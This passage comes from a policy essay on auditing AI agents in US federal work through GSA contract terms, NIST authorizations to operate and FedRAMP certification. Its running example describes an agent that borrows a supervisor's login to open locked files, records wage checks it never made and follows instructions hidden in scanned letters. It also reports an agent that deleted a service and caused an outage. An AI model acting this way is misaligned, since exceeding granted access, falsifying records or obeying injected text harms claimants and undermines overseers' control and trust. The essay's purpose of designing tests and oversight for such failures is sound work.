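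*Repeating the audit after changes.* GSA's clause calls for the vendor to make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency try a replacement model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. Fifteen days would be enough if the test is ready. Suppose the agency runs 1,300 scenarios, and staff read the 5% of transcripts that the grader flags plus 150 of the rest. Reading those 215 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 36 hours. An agency that still had to write its scenarios would probably spend the whole period writing them.

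The vendor can't always keep the old model running, because many companies build agents on a model that belongs to someone else. Zava notes that when the outside provider retires a model, the vendor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice in September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the benefits agent's replacement model failed its audit during a notice period like that, the agency could lose the old version before it had a safe new one. The contract should therefore require a fallback, such as a second model that has already passed or a plan for staff to take over the most urgent claims.

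Repeating the full audit for every small change would discourage useful fixes. A spelling correction in the instructions might need only a quick rerun of old scenarios, while a new model or new permission to issue payments would need the full audit. The agency should decide which changes need the full audit, since the vendor has an interest in calling every change minor.

GSA's suspension right is broad but hard to use. If the benefits agency relies on the agent for 100,000 cases a month, suspending it could delay payments to people who need them. Smaller remedies are more credible. For example, the agency could revoke the agent's access to the shared folder the same day it discovers a borrowed login, and let the rest of the work continue. Payment terms should also cover the cost of reviewing and correcting affected cases, which the decommissioning provision probably leaves to the agency.

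A company's standard terms may forbid automated probing of its service. GSA's clause overrides standard terms that conflict with it, according to Wiley's alert, but that priority might not extend to terms the agency adds. The agency should state in the contract that its audit terms also override the company's standard terms.

### Objections from vendors

Vendors can object that these terms depart from normal commercial practice. A company that sells one cloud service to thousands of customers doesn't want a separate test environment and change schedule for each. After the final clause came out, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will that parts of it could still "hamper technology companies from participating in the public sector marketplace". Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

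The history of the clause gives some reason to think that vendors can tolerate testing. GSA gave way on the license, foreign components and most of the ideological language, but in all three versions it kept the right to run its own tests. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the terms on access to successor models and production tests into their own contracts. Any buyer with a critical process would want similar protection.

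The requirement to keep an old model running until its successor passes the audit is probably the term that departs furthest from commercial practice. A vendor that builds on someone else's model can't promise this unless the developer agrees. Pullin and colleagues raise a related problem with the June draft, which is that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not even know they are supporting federal work. Where the vendor doesn't control the model, it is more realistic to require a fallback than a guarantee that the old model will stay available.

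Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA for a phased timeline and lighter compliance burdens. A $150,000 audit would take 3% of a $5 million contract but half of a $300,000 one. The agency should therefore pay for the audit and ask the vendor only to provide access and fix the problems it finds. The agency could also share results with other agencies that use the same agent with similar tools, though each would still have to test the agent with its own instructions and permissions.

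An auditor can measure behavior without seeing the model's weights or training data, so trade secrets should be less of an obstacle than vendors may fear. The auditor does need the agent's instructions and tool calls, which may be most of what a small vendor has built. A confidentiality agreement can protect this material while the auditor works inside the agency's systems. If the model's developer gives the vendor only a summary of the model's reasoning, the contract should require the vendor to give the auditor that summary and to ask the developer for the full reasoning under restricted access.

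Some vendors might still leave the market, and an agency that loses its best supplier could end up with a worse-behaved agent. That is a good reason to limit the full set of terms to agents that can do serious damage. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a partial alternative. An agency that runs such a model on its own computers can test it and keep the old version for as long as it likes without the developer's permission, though it may still depend on a contractor for the tools around the model.

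### Bargaining over discounted models

The government's power to insist on audit terms depends partly on how it buys. Through its OneGov program, GSA negotiates government-wide prices directly with technology companies. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their products for $1. In October 2026, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give agencies 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). That was less than eight months after what Burr & Forman had called the government's "very public breakup" with the company.

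Such discounts can weaken an agency's position. A vendor that earns almost nothing from a customer has little reason to build a test environment for it, and withholding a $1 payment gives the agency no leverage. The cap on decommissioning costs also shrinks, since 25% of a $1 order is 25 cents. An agency that buys at a nominal price should set any financial remedy as a fixed sum or a share of the normal price.

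When a deal sets no minimum purchase, the agency has less to offer in exchange for better terms, because it has promised the vendor no revenue. But it can withhold real claims until the audit is finished, without paying for unused service.

The savings could also pay for the audit. The monthly transcript review of the benefits agent takes about 280 hours, which would cost $28,000 at $100 an hour. A 40% discount would cover that if the agency's monthly bill at the normal price is at least $70,000, or 70 cents per case. If the agency spends the whole discount on more usage, it will have more transcripts to review and no money set aside for reviewing them.

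GSA has far more leverage than a single agency because it can change many contracts at once. It planned to add the AI clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of contracts with pre-negotiated prices, in an update scheduled for November 6, 2026. The law firm Bradley (2026) warned before an earlier planned update that vendors would have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts, a threat that one benefits agency could not credibly make to a major AI developer.

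The best time to ask for audit terms is before agencies depend on the product. Vendors presumably offer low prices hoping that customers will stay and pay more later, so they have the most reason to accept audit terms while they are still trying to win users. Some current deals will last for years. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes one whose discounts run through September 2028. If a OneGov agreement has no audit terms, an agency can add them to its own order, provided they fit within the scope of the main contract and the vendor accepts the order.

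## Making the audit a condition of the authority to operate

A contract can give the benefits agency the right to audit its agent, but the authorizing official, not the contracting officer, decides whether the agent may run. The official does this by signing or refusing the authority to operate (ATO), and an agency may not put a system into operation without an ATO. The official can therefore hold up the launch until they receive a behavioral audit. But the ATO is a decision about security and privacy, and an agent inventing a wage check isn't obviously a security problem.

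### How an agency reaches the decision

Agencies prepare the decision through a process called the Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out seven steps, which for the benefits agent would go roughly like this:

1. *Prepare.* The agency names the people responsible and decides how much risk it will tolerate. It could set its limit of 10 misused logins a month here.
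2. *Categorize.* Staff rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. Benefit claims would probably rate at least moderate.
3. *Select.* They start from the standard set of safeguards for that rating, called controls, and adjust it to the system.
4. *Implement.* The agency and the vendor put the controls in place, such as limits on which folders the agent can open.
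5. *Assess.* An assessor checks whether the controls work.
6. *Authorize.* The authorizing official reads the results and accepts or rejects the remaining risk.
7. *Monitor.* The agency keeps checking the controls, and any changes to the system, for as long as it runs.

The agency should add the behavioral audit at the third step, because the assessor works from the list of controls that staff select then. If nobody mentions the audit until the sixth step, the official has to choose between delaying the launch and authorizing the system without it.

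### Controls that could carry the audit

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is the federal catalog of these safeguards. NIST wrote it for information systems in general, but many controls leave blanks for the agency to fill in, such as how often to run a test and how thorough to make it. Several could hold part of a behavioral audit:

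| Control | Normal use | Use for the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer testing (SA-11) | The developer tests the product, documents the results and fixes flaws | The vendor runs a set of practice scenarios on every version |
| Control assessment (CA-2) | An assessor checks whether the controls work as intended | An independent evaluator runs the agency's secret scenarios |
| Penetration testing (CA-8) | Skilled testers attack the system | Testers hide instructions in scanned letters |
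| Audit logs (the AU controls) | The system records chosen events, and staff look for unusual activity | The agency keeps full transcripts and reviews them monthly |
| Change control (CM-3 and CM-4) | Staff analyze and approve changes before making them | The model, its instructions and its tools count as controlled settings |
| Continuous monitoring (CA-7) | The agency tracks chosen measures of security | The official receives the confirmed failure rate every month |

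A behavioral audit needs a finding from someone other than the vendor, and developer testing doesn't provide one because the vendor does it. CSF Tools' *SA-11* shows the developer testing control in the standard sets for moderate and high ratings and for privacy, but not in the set for low ratings. An agent on a low-rated system without personal information would therefore get no developer testing unless somebody added the control.

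Penetration testing suits the hidden-instructions test because its purpose, according to Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, is to measure how well a system resists adversaries. The locked-file test has no adversary, so a penetration tester could reasonably leave it out. An agent with valid access that looks for a way around its limits is more like a careless employee than a hacker, so this test fits better under control assessment, where NIST's optional additions include an insider threat assessment.

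An assessor also needs rules to test the agent against. NIST already has agencies give people written rules of behavior before they get access to a system. The benefits agency could write similar rules telling its agent to use only the credentials issued to it, refer locked files to a supervisor, and record only checks that took place. The agency could put these rules in both the security plan and the agent's instructions, and the assessor could then measure how often the agent breaks them.

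### Whether bad behavior is a security problem

The main legal objection rests on the definition of information security, which the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* gives as protecting information and systems from "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction" to provide integrity, confidentiality and availability. A vendor could argue that how well an agent does its job is therefore outside the authorizing official's authority. That argument is valid for only some behaviors.

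The borrowed login clearly falls within the definition. The agency issued it to a supervisor, so the agent had no authority to open the file with it, even if the payment was correct. The definition does not require an attacker, because NIST counts "human or machine errors" among the threats to a system. Hidden instructions also qualify, since an outsider uses them to change an official record.

It is slightly harder to judge whether a destructive action was authorized when the agent had genuine permissions. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a report that Kiro, an Amazon agent, deleted a software service to rebuild it, without needing a person's approval, and caused a 13-hour outage. The deletion shouldn't count as authorized just because the system allowed it. An employee who has permission to delete files for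 maintenance isn't authorized to delete all of them, and the same reasoning should apply to an agent.

It is arguable whether the statute covers false records. It defines integrity as guarding against "improper" modification and includes the authenticity of information. If the benefits agent reports a wage check that nobody made, the entry is improper in the ordinary sense of the word, and it is inauthentic because it passes as a record of a real check. A narrow reader would still treat the entry as poor work, like a caseworker's mistake, because the agent has permission to write in the claimant's file. The case for coverage is weakest for an honest error, such as a misread wage figure, and strongest when the false entry conceals what the agent did, because investigators use such records to reconstruct an incident.

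If an agent is authorized to decide claims and turns down people with Spanish surnames more often, it has not opened or changed anything without authority, so its unfairness doesn't count as a security risk. The privacy side of the framework gives agencies some basis for considering it. NIST recognizes that some privacy risks come from authorized uses of personal information, and a footnote lets agencies consider a system's wider effects on people's behavior and autonomy, but this is weak support for a fairness threshold in an ATO. The official who accepts the risk of high-impact AI under OMB's memo M-25-21 is better placed to judge unequal treatment. The authorizing official could still require that person's signature before the agent starts work, so that a single audit informs both decisions.

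The statute also has a broader term, "incident", which includes violations of an agency's security or acceptable use policies. If the benefits agency's policy forbids agents to record checks they did not make, a false record of a wage check is arguably a security incident, which strengthens the case for testing agents for false records. But the definition also covers any "violation of law", which read literally would make every unlawful benefits decision a security matter. A court or an agency lawyer would probably read it more narrowly.

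In practice, the official may have more freedom than the legal argument suggests. NIST (2021) explains in its FAQ on the authorize step that only the authorizing official can accept the risk. A vendor that dislikes an audit condition can complain to the agency's leaders, but it can't authorize the system itself. The more likely obstacle is that the official never asks for an audit, because no rule requires one and the agency wants the agent running.

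### NIST's planned overlays for agents

A control overlay could make the request routine. An overlay is a complete set of controls and guidance, adapted from the standard ones for a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST announced a concept paper for a series of AI overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents that work together (NIST, 2025). According to DHInsights, NIST expected to publish a first draft overlay early in fiscal 2026, which began that October.

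The work has gone more slowly. In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which produces forecasts or scores. On October 20, 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed both agent overlays as "proposed use cases" and offered no draft of either. No overlay text therefore required behavioral testing of agents. According to the page, the whole series is meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the eventual drafts may not cover much beyond the borrowed login and the hidden instructions.

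The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new name does not mean that NIST has a different kind of system in mind, and Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST renamed the project but left its earlier documents as they were, so anyone searching for the rules on agents will need to look under both names.

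An overlay for single agents could require the assessor to test whether an agent uses credentials nobody issued to it, and require logs that record where each credential came from. The overlay for groups would also need to require tests of the agents working together. Suppose one agent summarizes claimants' letters and a second agent decides the claims from those summaries. The first might copy an instruction hidden in a letter into its summary without obeying it, and the second might then follow the instruction because it came from a trusted agent. Testers who examined each agent alone could miss this, so they would have to send the letter through the whole chain.

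Publishing the overlays would not by itself make them mandatory, because NIST describes them as guidelines. OMB or an agency would probably have to tell officials to use them. But an agency can already tailor its own controls at the third step of the framework, so it does not need to wait for NIST.

### Deciding what to do with a borderline result

The audit fits into the package of documents the authorizing official already receives. The agent's permissions and logging belong in the security plan, the audit finding in the assessment report, and any repairs in the plan for fixing weaknesses. NIST also allows an executive summary, which should include the finding too, since a senior official is unlikely to read far into an appendix of transcripts.

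Under NIST's separation of roles, the official who owns the benefits system can't also authorize it, which keeps the decision away from the person with the launch deadline. A representative may do all the preparatory work for the authorizing official, including reading the failed transcripts, but may not accept the risk. Because the claims contain personal information, the agency's senior privacy official must also review the package.

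Suppose the agent used the supervisor's login in four of the 1,260 runs, when the agency had decided to allow at most two. That rate would mean about six misused logins a month, which is below the limit of 10. But the 95% upper bound is about 15, so the agency can't be confident that the agent meets the limit.

Refusing the ATO best protects claimants' records, though claims would take longer if the agency had counted on the agent to process them. Refusing is much easier before launch, because NIST requires all activity to stop if an official denies authorization to a system already in use. A benefits agency might find that harder to accept than a few misused logins.

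The official could limit the agent's tools instead. In the test, the agent opened the shared folder because it needed a form. If staff moved the forms elsewhere and removed the agent's access to the folder, it could no longer find that login. But it might still look for another way around a locked file. In Lim and Neo's experiment, models that rarely used a colleague's credential almost always got around a write-protected file, so the agency would have to test the restricted version too.

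Human approval is another option, but it has to come at the right moment. A caseworker who sees only the finished decision will see a correct payment and approve it. The agent should stop when it reaches a locked file and hand the case to a caseworker. With 2,000 such cases a month at ten minutes each, this would take about 333 hours, the work of roughly two full-time employees. Checking all 100,000 decisions would take 50 times as long and would be less likely to reveal the borrowed login.

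An official could also authorize the agent for 90 days. NIST does not allow an "interim" ATO, but it does allow a short-term authorization so that an agency can test a system in its real setting while finishing the controls. This would limit how long the problem lasts, but it would not make the agent safer in the meantime. Over 90 days the agent would meet roughly 6,000 locked files and, at the rate in the test, misuse about 19 logins.

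For this result, the best decision is probably to authorize the agent for 90 days, on the condition that it loses access to the shared folder and hands every locked file to staff. Software could check each login against the credentials issued to the agent and alert someone the same day if they didn't match. Before the 90 days ended, the evaluator would test the repaired agent on new scenarios.

The end date will matter only if the agency is ready to stop using the agent. After three months, the agency may have moved its caseworkers to other jobs, and the official would face strong pressure to renew the authorization regardless of the new test's results. The agency should keep enough staff to handle the most urgent claims and write down in advance what result would justify renewal.

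If hidden instructions in a letter led the agent to approve a false claim even once, the official should not let the agent issue decisions, because criminals could reuse the letter. The agent could still draft decisions for caseworkers who check the original documents.

Whatever the official chooses, the restrictions should go into the terms and conditions that accompany the ATO. The agency has to verify them as part of its continuous monitoring, and NIST says an official can rescind the authorization if they are violated.

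### Changes that should reopen the decision

An ATO can run for a fixed period or continue indefinitely under a strong monitoring program. In either case, some events should prompt a new review. NIST's examples include a new threat, new mission requirements, a significant change to the system, and a result that exceeds one of the agency's own thresholds. NIST defines a significant change as one that is likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy posture.

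An agency has to test a new model to tell whether it meets that definition, as with OMB's similar wording for high-impact AI. Agencies also have a reason to read the definition narrowly. On OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a page of comments on an earlier draft of the framework, Walter Houser wrote that many had come to treat every change as insignificant, largely to avoid reauthorization. He opposed a list of examples because he feared agencies would also put off useful upgrades.

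Houser's concern about upgrades is fair, so the response should depend on the kind of change. The ATO could name the changes in advance and attach a test to each:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | The full audit, before the new version handles real claims |
| New tool or wider permission | Tests of each unwanted behavior that the tool makes possible |
| New instructions | The old scenarios, or the full audit if the change affects a prohibition |
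| New type of claim | New scenarios based on that work |
| Failure rate above the limit in a monthly review | An immediate restriction, followed by a review of the ATO |
| New method of attack | A test of that attack |

The list should include instructions, even though editing a paragraph looks trivial compared with replacing a model. Lim and Neo's experiment showed how much a single written prohibition can matter. An editor who deleted such a sentence to shorten the benefits agent's instructions could invalidate the audit's result without changing the software.

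Tools can also interact. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SA-11*, in discussing developer testing, warns that connecting components in new ways or upgrading them may weaken controls that worked before. A search tool that makes old mail easier to find could be harmless when a caseworker uses it but give the agent hundreds of forgotten passwords.

The agency can enforce this list only if it hears about the changes, so it also needs the notice term in its contract.

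### Thousands of agents under one authorization

This method assumes that an agency has one agent and one ATO. But an ATO covers a system, and some systems now let employees build their own agents. The largest known example is GenAI.mil, an AI platform that the Defense Department (which also calls itself the Department of War) opened in December 2025. A later addition, Agent Designer, uses Google's Gemini to build an agent from a description in plain English. The department's *Launch of Agent Designer* announced that all 3 million personnel could create such agents and share them with their teams "for immediate deployment".

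A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April 2026, less than five weeks after the launch, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, gave a figure of 100,000 at a conference that month, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The total has since passed half a million, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which sells the tool.

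All these agents can run under an authorization for unclassified work. The official told Breaking Defense that the authorization shows compliance with "rigorous security controls for handling DoW information". The platform may well comply, but whoever signed the authorization can't have known what 103,000 agents would do, because most of them did not exist yet. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief of the department's AI office, also praised a team that evaluates the safety and reliability of work done with AI. The article doesn't report how many agents the team has tested.

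Auditing each agent separately is not feasible. If staff read 215 transcripts per agent at ten minutes each, as in the benefits agency's audit of a new version, 103,000 agents would take about 3.7 million hours. That is a year's work for roughly 2,000 people, and by the end of that year there would be several times as many agents.

Most agents probably don't need an audit. Popular ones draft reports for a person to review. AFLCMC's *Tinker AI workshop draws overflow crowd* describes an Air Force workshop where trainers demonstrated an agent that draws on a single document, such as the dress regulations. An agent that can only read the dress regulations can give bad advice, but it can't delete a database. The danger comes from the few agents with powerful tools, and a platform's owner can control who gets those tools.

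The authorizing official could therefore approve a set of limits for the whole platform. By default, an employee's agent could write drafts and read any file its user may read, but it could not send or delete anything, or make payments. Evaluators would audit the platform with those permissions and with many sets of instructions, including careless ones that real employees have written. Anyone who wanted an agent with wider permissions would have to register it and get a separate audit. The platform would enforce the limits in software, so they wouldn't depend on 3 million people knowing about them.

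Under a related NIST arrangement called a type authorization, one decision covers many copies of a system with the same specifications, information processing and controls. This would work if 20 field offices used identical copies of the benefits agent. It doesn't fit agents that employees design themselves, because each has its own instructions, which can change its behavior.

The platform's owner would also have to monitor what the agents do. The 1.1 million sessions average only about 11 per agent, although Breaking Defense notes that a popular agent may account for thousands a week. Reviewers should sample sessions, which gives popular agents more weight, because a random sample of agents would consist mostly of ones that hardly anybody uses. They should separately check every agent with unusual permissions.

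Under these limits, employees who want an agent to send routine replies would have to wait for an audit, and some would go back to doing the work by hand or use an unapproved tool outside the platform. The owner could reduce the wait by offering a few audited templates, such as one for an agent that may send mail only to addresses inside the department.

### National security systems

GenAI.mil also shows how the rules can change when the same software moves to another network. OMB's AI memos exempt national security systems. Under U.S. Code, these include systems used for intelligence, for command of military forces or as part of a weapon, and any system that classification rules protect at all times. A system critical to a military mission also qualifies, unless it is used for routine administration such as payroll or logistics.

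The exemption therefore depends on the system and doesn't cover everything the Defense Department runs. An agent that prepares payroll forms on an unclassified network would normally fall outside it, so the safeguards for high-impact AI could apply if its output met OMB's definition. But Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that the department also plans to put leading AI models on its secret and top-secret networks. The same payroll agent on a secret network would be part of a national security system, so the civilian AI safeguards would no longer apply.

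National security systems still need authorization. NIST developed the Risk Management Framework with defense and intelligence officials and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these systems. A defense official could attach the same behavioral tests and conditions to an authority to operate, using evaluators with security clearances and scenarios that stay on the classified network. An executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The summary mentions cyber defense but no tests of how agents behave at work.

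Officials under pressure to move faster might drop such a condition. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes a team that can waive requirements not set by statute and take other obstacles to the deputy secretary. The team could waive the audit if only department policy required it, but not if Congress wrote it into law.

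## Adding behavior to cloud certification

An authorizing official can require an audit for only one agency's system. If 20 agencies use the same cloud-based agent, 20 officials would have to ask for much the same evidence. FedRAMP exists to prevent this repetition in security reviews, so it could in principle do the same for behavioral audits. But it has spent the past two years trying to certify more services with less work for vendors, and a new test would add to that work.

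### Certification under the 2026 rules

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 in June. They make a newer, more automated process called 20x the main route to certification. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* states that new certifications under the older process, Rev5, will end on June 11, 2027. It also explains that FedRAMP replaced the word "authorization" with "certification" because too many people believed that a FedRAMP authorization meant the whole government had accepted a product's risk.

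In July, FedRAMP (2026) described the four classes that replace the old low, moderate and high levels. In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, Will (2026) counted the 20x certifications as of November 3.

| Class | Roughly replaces | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | "FedRAMP Ready", an entry-level status | 7 |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilot program, no full ones |
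| C | Moderate | About 14 from the pilot program, one full |
| D | High | None, with a pilot planned for late 2026 |

A vendor can enter Class A with a common private-sector security report, and has 12 months after winning its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class. The benefits agent handles medical files and earnings, so its agency would probably want Class C or higher.

Under FedRAMP's older process, vendors described their security mainly in long written plans. Under 20x, a vendor must show that it meets a list of key security indicators, which are short statements of security outcomes such as "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited." For most classes, an assessor checks the vendor's evidence, and FedRAMP reviews the package before certifying the service. Each agency then reuses the package in its own ATO.

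### Where AI appears in the rules

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains 46 indicators, none of which mentions an AI model or its behavior. Some set closely related requirements for vendors, who must test changes automatically as they deploy them, limit each account to the access it needs, and secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity.

A vendor could do all of this without learning how the benefits agent reacts to a locked file. The automated test might check only that a new model starts up and answers. The access limits would keep the agent's own account out of the file but wouldn't stop the agent from using a supervisor's account. That login may not look suspicious, because it would be valid and come from inside the agency.

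FedRAMP's rule on vulnerabilities is more promising. *20x Class A Related Rules* (FedRAMP, 2026) requires vendors to look for weaknesses of every kind and keep verifying that their systems are "operating as intended and documented". If a vendor's documents state that its agent uses only the credentials issued to it, an agent that uses someone else's login isn't operating as documented. The vendor would arguably have to treat this as a vulnerability and fix it. But the vendor writes the documents and can avoid this obligation by leaving that statement out.

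A serious failure might also count as a reportable incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that vendors must now report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, but no longer have to report a merely potential loss. If an agent opened a claimant's file with a borrowed login, the incident would probably meet this definition, but a failed attempt to use the login might not.

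Every three months, the vendor must also send its agency customers a report that lists any such incidents or attests that there were none. An agency could learn from the report that an agent it uses had misbehaved elsewhere. But the vendor can't report a failure it doesn't know about, and it may never hear about one that an agency found in its own transcripts.

Some agents fall partly outside these rules. FedRAMP does not cover software that a vendor supplies for installation on an agency's systems but does not help operate. If a coding agent runs on programmers' computers, certification might cover the cloud model it calls but not the program that carries out the model's commands.

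### How FedRAMP has treated AI services

FedRAMP came closest to judging AI models themselves in 2024, when it drafted a plan to prioritize some AI services and compare them on benchmarks. In the final version, it asked vendors only for model cards and said that the purpose was not to assess performance. FedRAMP removed the framework from its website in January 2025, after President Trump rescinded a set of Biden administration orders, according to the FedRAMP (2026) changelog.

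A new fast track followed in August 2025, for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set these conditions:

- business features such as single sign-on and control over what each user may do
- a guarantee that information from training on customer data stays in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
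- availability through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule
- readiness to meet the 20x requirements within two months

FedRAMP's criteria included no test of behavior. FedRAMP used them to decide which services to handle first, so the omission did not lower the security standard. FedRAMP also wrote the criteria for chat services, where a bad answer usually does less damage than a bad action by an agent.

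OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the fast track. Perplexity, an AI search company, became the second in November 2025 (Nazzaro, 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*). Perplexity received a Class B certification in February 2026 (FedRAMP, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*) and then became the first company of any kind to earn a full Class C certification under 20x. Will reports that ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the pilot program, Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B certification, and Anthropic has started the process.

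Certification already extends to products sold as agents. Vanta received a Class C certification in July, presumably through the pilot. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) describes the certified product as an "agentic trust platform" that helps agencies with compliance.

### Faster reviews with a narrower purpose

FedRAMP had good reason to speed up. When fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, final reviews took more than a year and nearly 90 services were waiting, but FedRAMP planned to finish only 50 that year. It finished 131 under the traditional process, compared with just over 350 in the previous 13 years combined, and also granted 13 pilot authorizations under 20x. FedRAMP (2025) reports that final reviews had fallen to less than 30 days.

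In fiscal 2026, FedRAMP extended the pilot to moderate-level services. It counted 14 qualifying submissions for that phase and granted the first authorizations in March (FedRAMP, 2026). By early November, nearly 100 products had begun the 20x process, according to Will.

FedRAMP could move faster partly because its governing board let final reviewers concentrate on whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to eliminate all risk themselves. The 2026 rules go further by removing most of the settings that FedRAMP used to prescribe for security controls. Vendors now choose and document their own.

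A quick review has advantages for AI because a vendor may replace its model several times during a year-long review. But a review meant to inform agencies should also cover how an agent behaves.

A behavioral audit would not have to slow the final review. The 30 days begin when FedRAMP receives the package, so an evaluator could do the audit earlier, while the assessor checks security. FedRAMP's staff would then need to confirm only that the finding was complete and matched the version the vendor was offering. The vendor would still have to pay for the audit and wait for it.

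### New models after certification

A behavioral finding applies to one version of an agent, but vendors can change an agent after it is certified. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), the OMB memo numbered M-24-15, directed FedRAMP to let vendors generally change certified services without advance approval. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had complained in 2023 that approval of a significant change took 4 to 12 months under the old system. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* announced that vendors no longer had to ask permission to improve their own services.

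Vendors now notify agencies instead, and the amount of notice depends on the kind of change. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) gives examples that involve AI:

| Kind of change | Example | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as by training on it | 30 business days before the change, with final plans 10 business days before |
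| Adaptive | More models in an approved AI service, with no exposure of federal data to new services | Up to 10 business days after the change |
| Routine | Ordinary fixes and improvements (no AI example) | None |

FedRAMP does not specifically mention replacing a model, but a vendor could reasonably treat that as an adaptive change. The benefits agency might then learn of the replacement two weeks later, after the new model had handled about 46,000 cases. If the vendor only edited the agent's standing instructions, it could call the edit a routine improvement and not notify anyone.

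These categories make sense for security, because another model behind the same protections adds little risk of a break-in. But a scan of the service's security settings wouldn't reveal a change in behavior as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2.

Suppose a vendor replaces its model every two months and an audit takes three weeks. If the auditor starts only when the notice arrives, each new model could run for five weeks without an audit, for a total of 30 weeks a year. If FedRAMP had to approve every model first, no unaudited version would handle claims, but each improvement would arrive at least three weeks late. If approvals took 4 to 12 months, as they used to, the vendor would have replaced the model again before the first approval arrived.

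In M-24-15, OMB says it wants FedRAMP to monitor mainly a vendor's process for making changes, not each change. FedRAMP could therefore check that a vendor runs behavioral tests on every new model before release, without approving the releases themselves. The certification page could show which version an evaluator last audited and mark any newer one as unaudited. The vendor could still release a new model, and each agency could decide whether to use it before it is audited.

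An agency has that choice only if the vendor keeps the old version running for a while. Otherwise, an agency that insists on audited versions would have to stop work at every update. The agency therefore still needs the contract terms on notice and access to older versions. These terms would still let vendors follow FedRAMP's rules, which a vendor might argue agencies are obliged to allow. Giving notice early still meets FedRAMP's deadline, and an agency that waits to adopt a model doesn't prevent the vendor from releasing it to others.

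The notification rules also do not apply to Class A. Those vendors must list transformative changes in their quarterly reports, but a new model would usually not count as one. An agency trying out an agent at this level may therefore not hear about a new model unless its contract requires notice.

### A required indicator

FedRAMP could add a 47th indicator for services in which a model calls tools. It might read: "The vendor persistently measures how often each AI model in the service uses credentials, data or tools beyond those granted to it, and gives agencies the results for each version."

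Many existing indicators also require a vendor to keep reviewing something but set no passing score. An agent that borrowed a login in 5% of tests would satisfy the new indicator if the vendor measured and disclosed that rate. FedRAMP could hardly choose one limit for every use. At the benefits agency, with 2,000 locked files a month, a 5% rate would mean 100 misused logins a month. An office that gives the same agent no access to shared folders might reasonably accept a 5% rate.

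The main advantage of an indicator is that it would apply to vendors that would never volunteer their results. Vendors would also have to test each new model to stay certified. But they would be testing a standard configuration, and the results might not hold once the benefits agency added its own instructions and connected its records system.

FedRAMP's security assessment is presumed adequate, so adding a behavioral indicator could make it harder for an agency to run its own tests. Today, a vendor that refuses to hand over transcripts has a fairly weak argument, since the assessment doesn't examine behavior. If the assessment included a behavioral indicator, the vendor could argue that FedRAMP had already settled the matter. FedRAMP would need to state in the indicator that it covers only the standard configuration and does not replace an agency's own tests.

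### An audit published with the certification

Under a voluntary design, the vendor would have an outside evaluator audit its agent and include the written finding in its certification data. FedRAMP would specify what the finding reports, including the version, the tools, the number of scenarios and the failures of each kind, but would not judge the result. Agencies could then compare products before buying one.

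Much of the system needed to share audit findings already exists. Vendors share certification data with agencies through online "trust centers", and a vendor that denies an agency access must notify FedRAMP within five business days. Since November 2, FedRAMP's public marketplace has also listed the outside resources that each product uses. FedRAMP could add the model version and the date of the last audit to these listings. The full finding could stay in the trust center, since the details of a failed test might help an attacker.

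Voluntary disclosure favors good results. If ten vendors commissioned audits and the four with the worst results kept them private, agencies would see six reassuring reports and couldn't tell the other four vendors from those that had never commissioned an audit. FedRAMP could reduce this problem by requiring any vendor that joins the program to register each audit before it starts and disclose the result, whatever it is.

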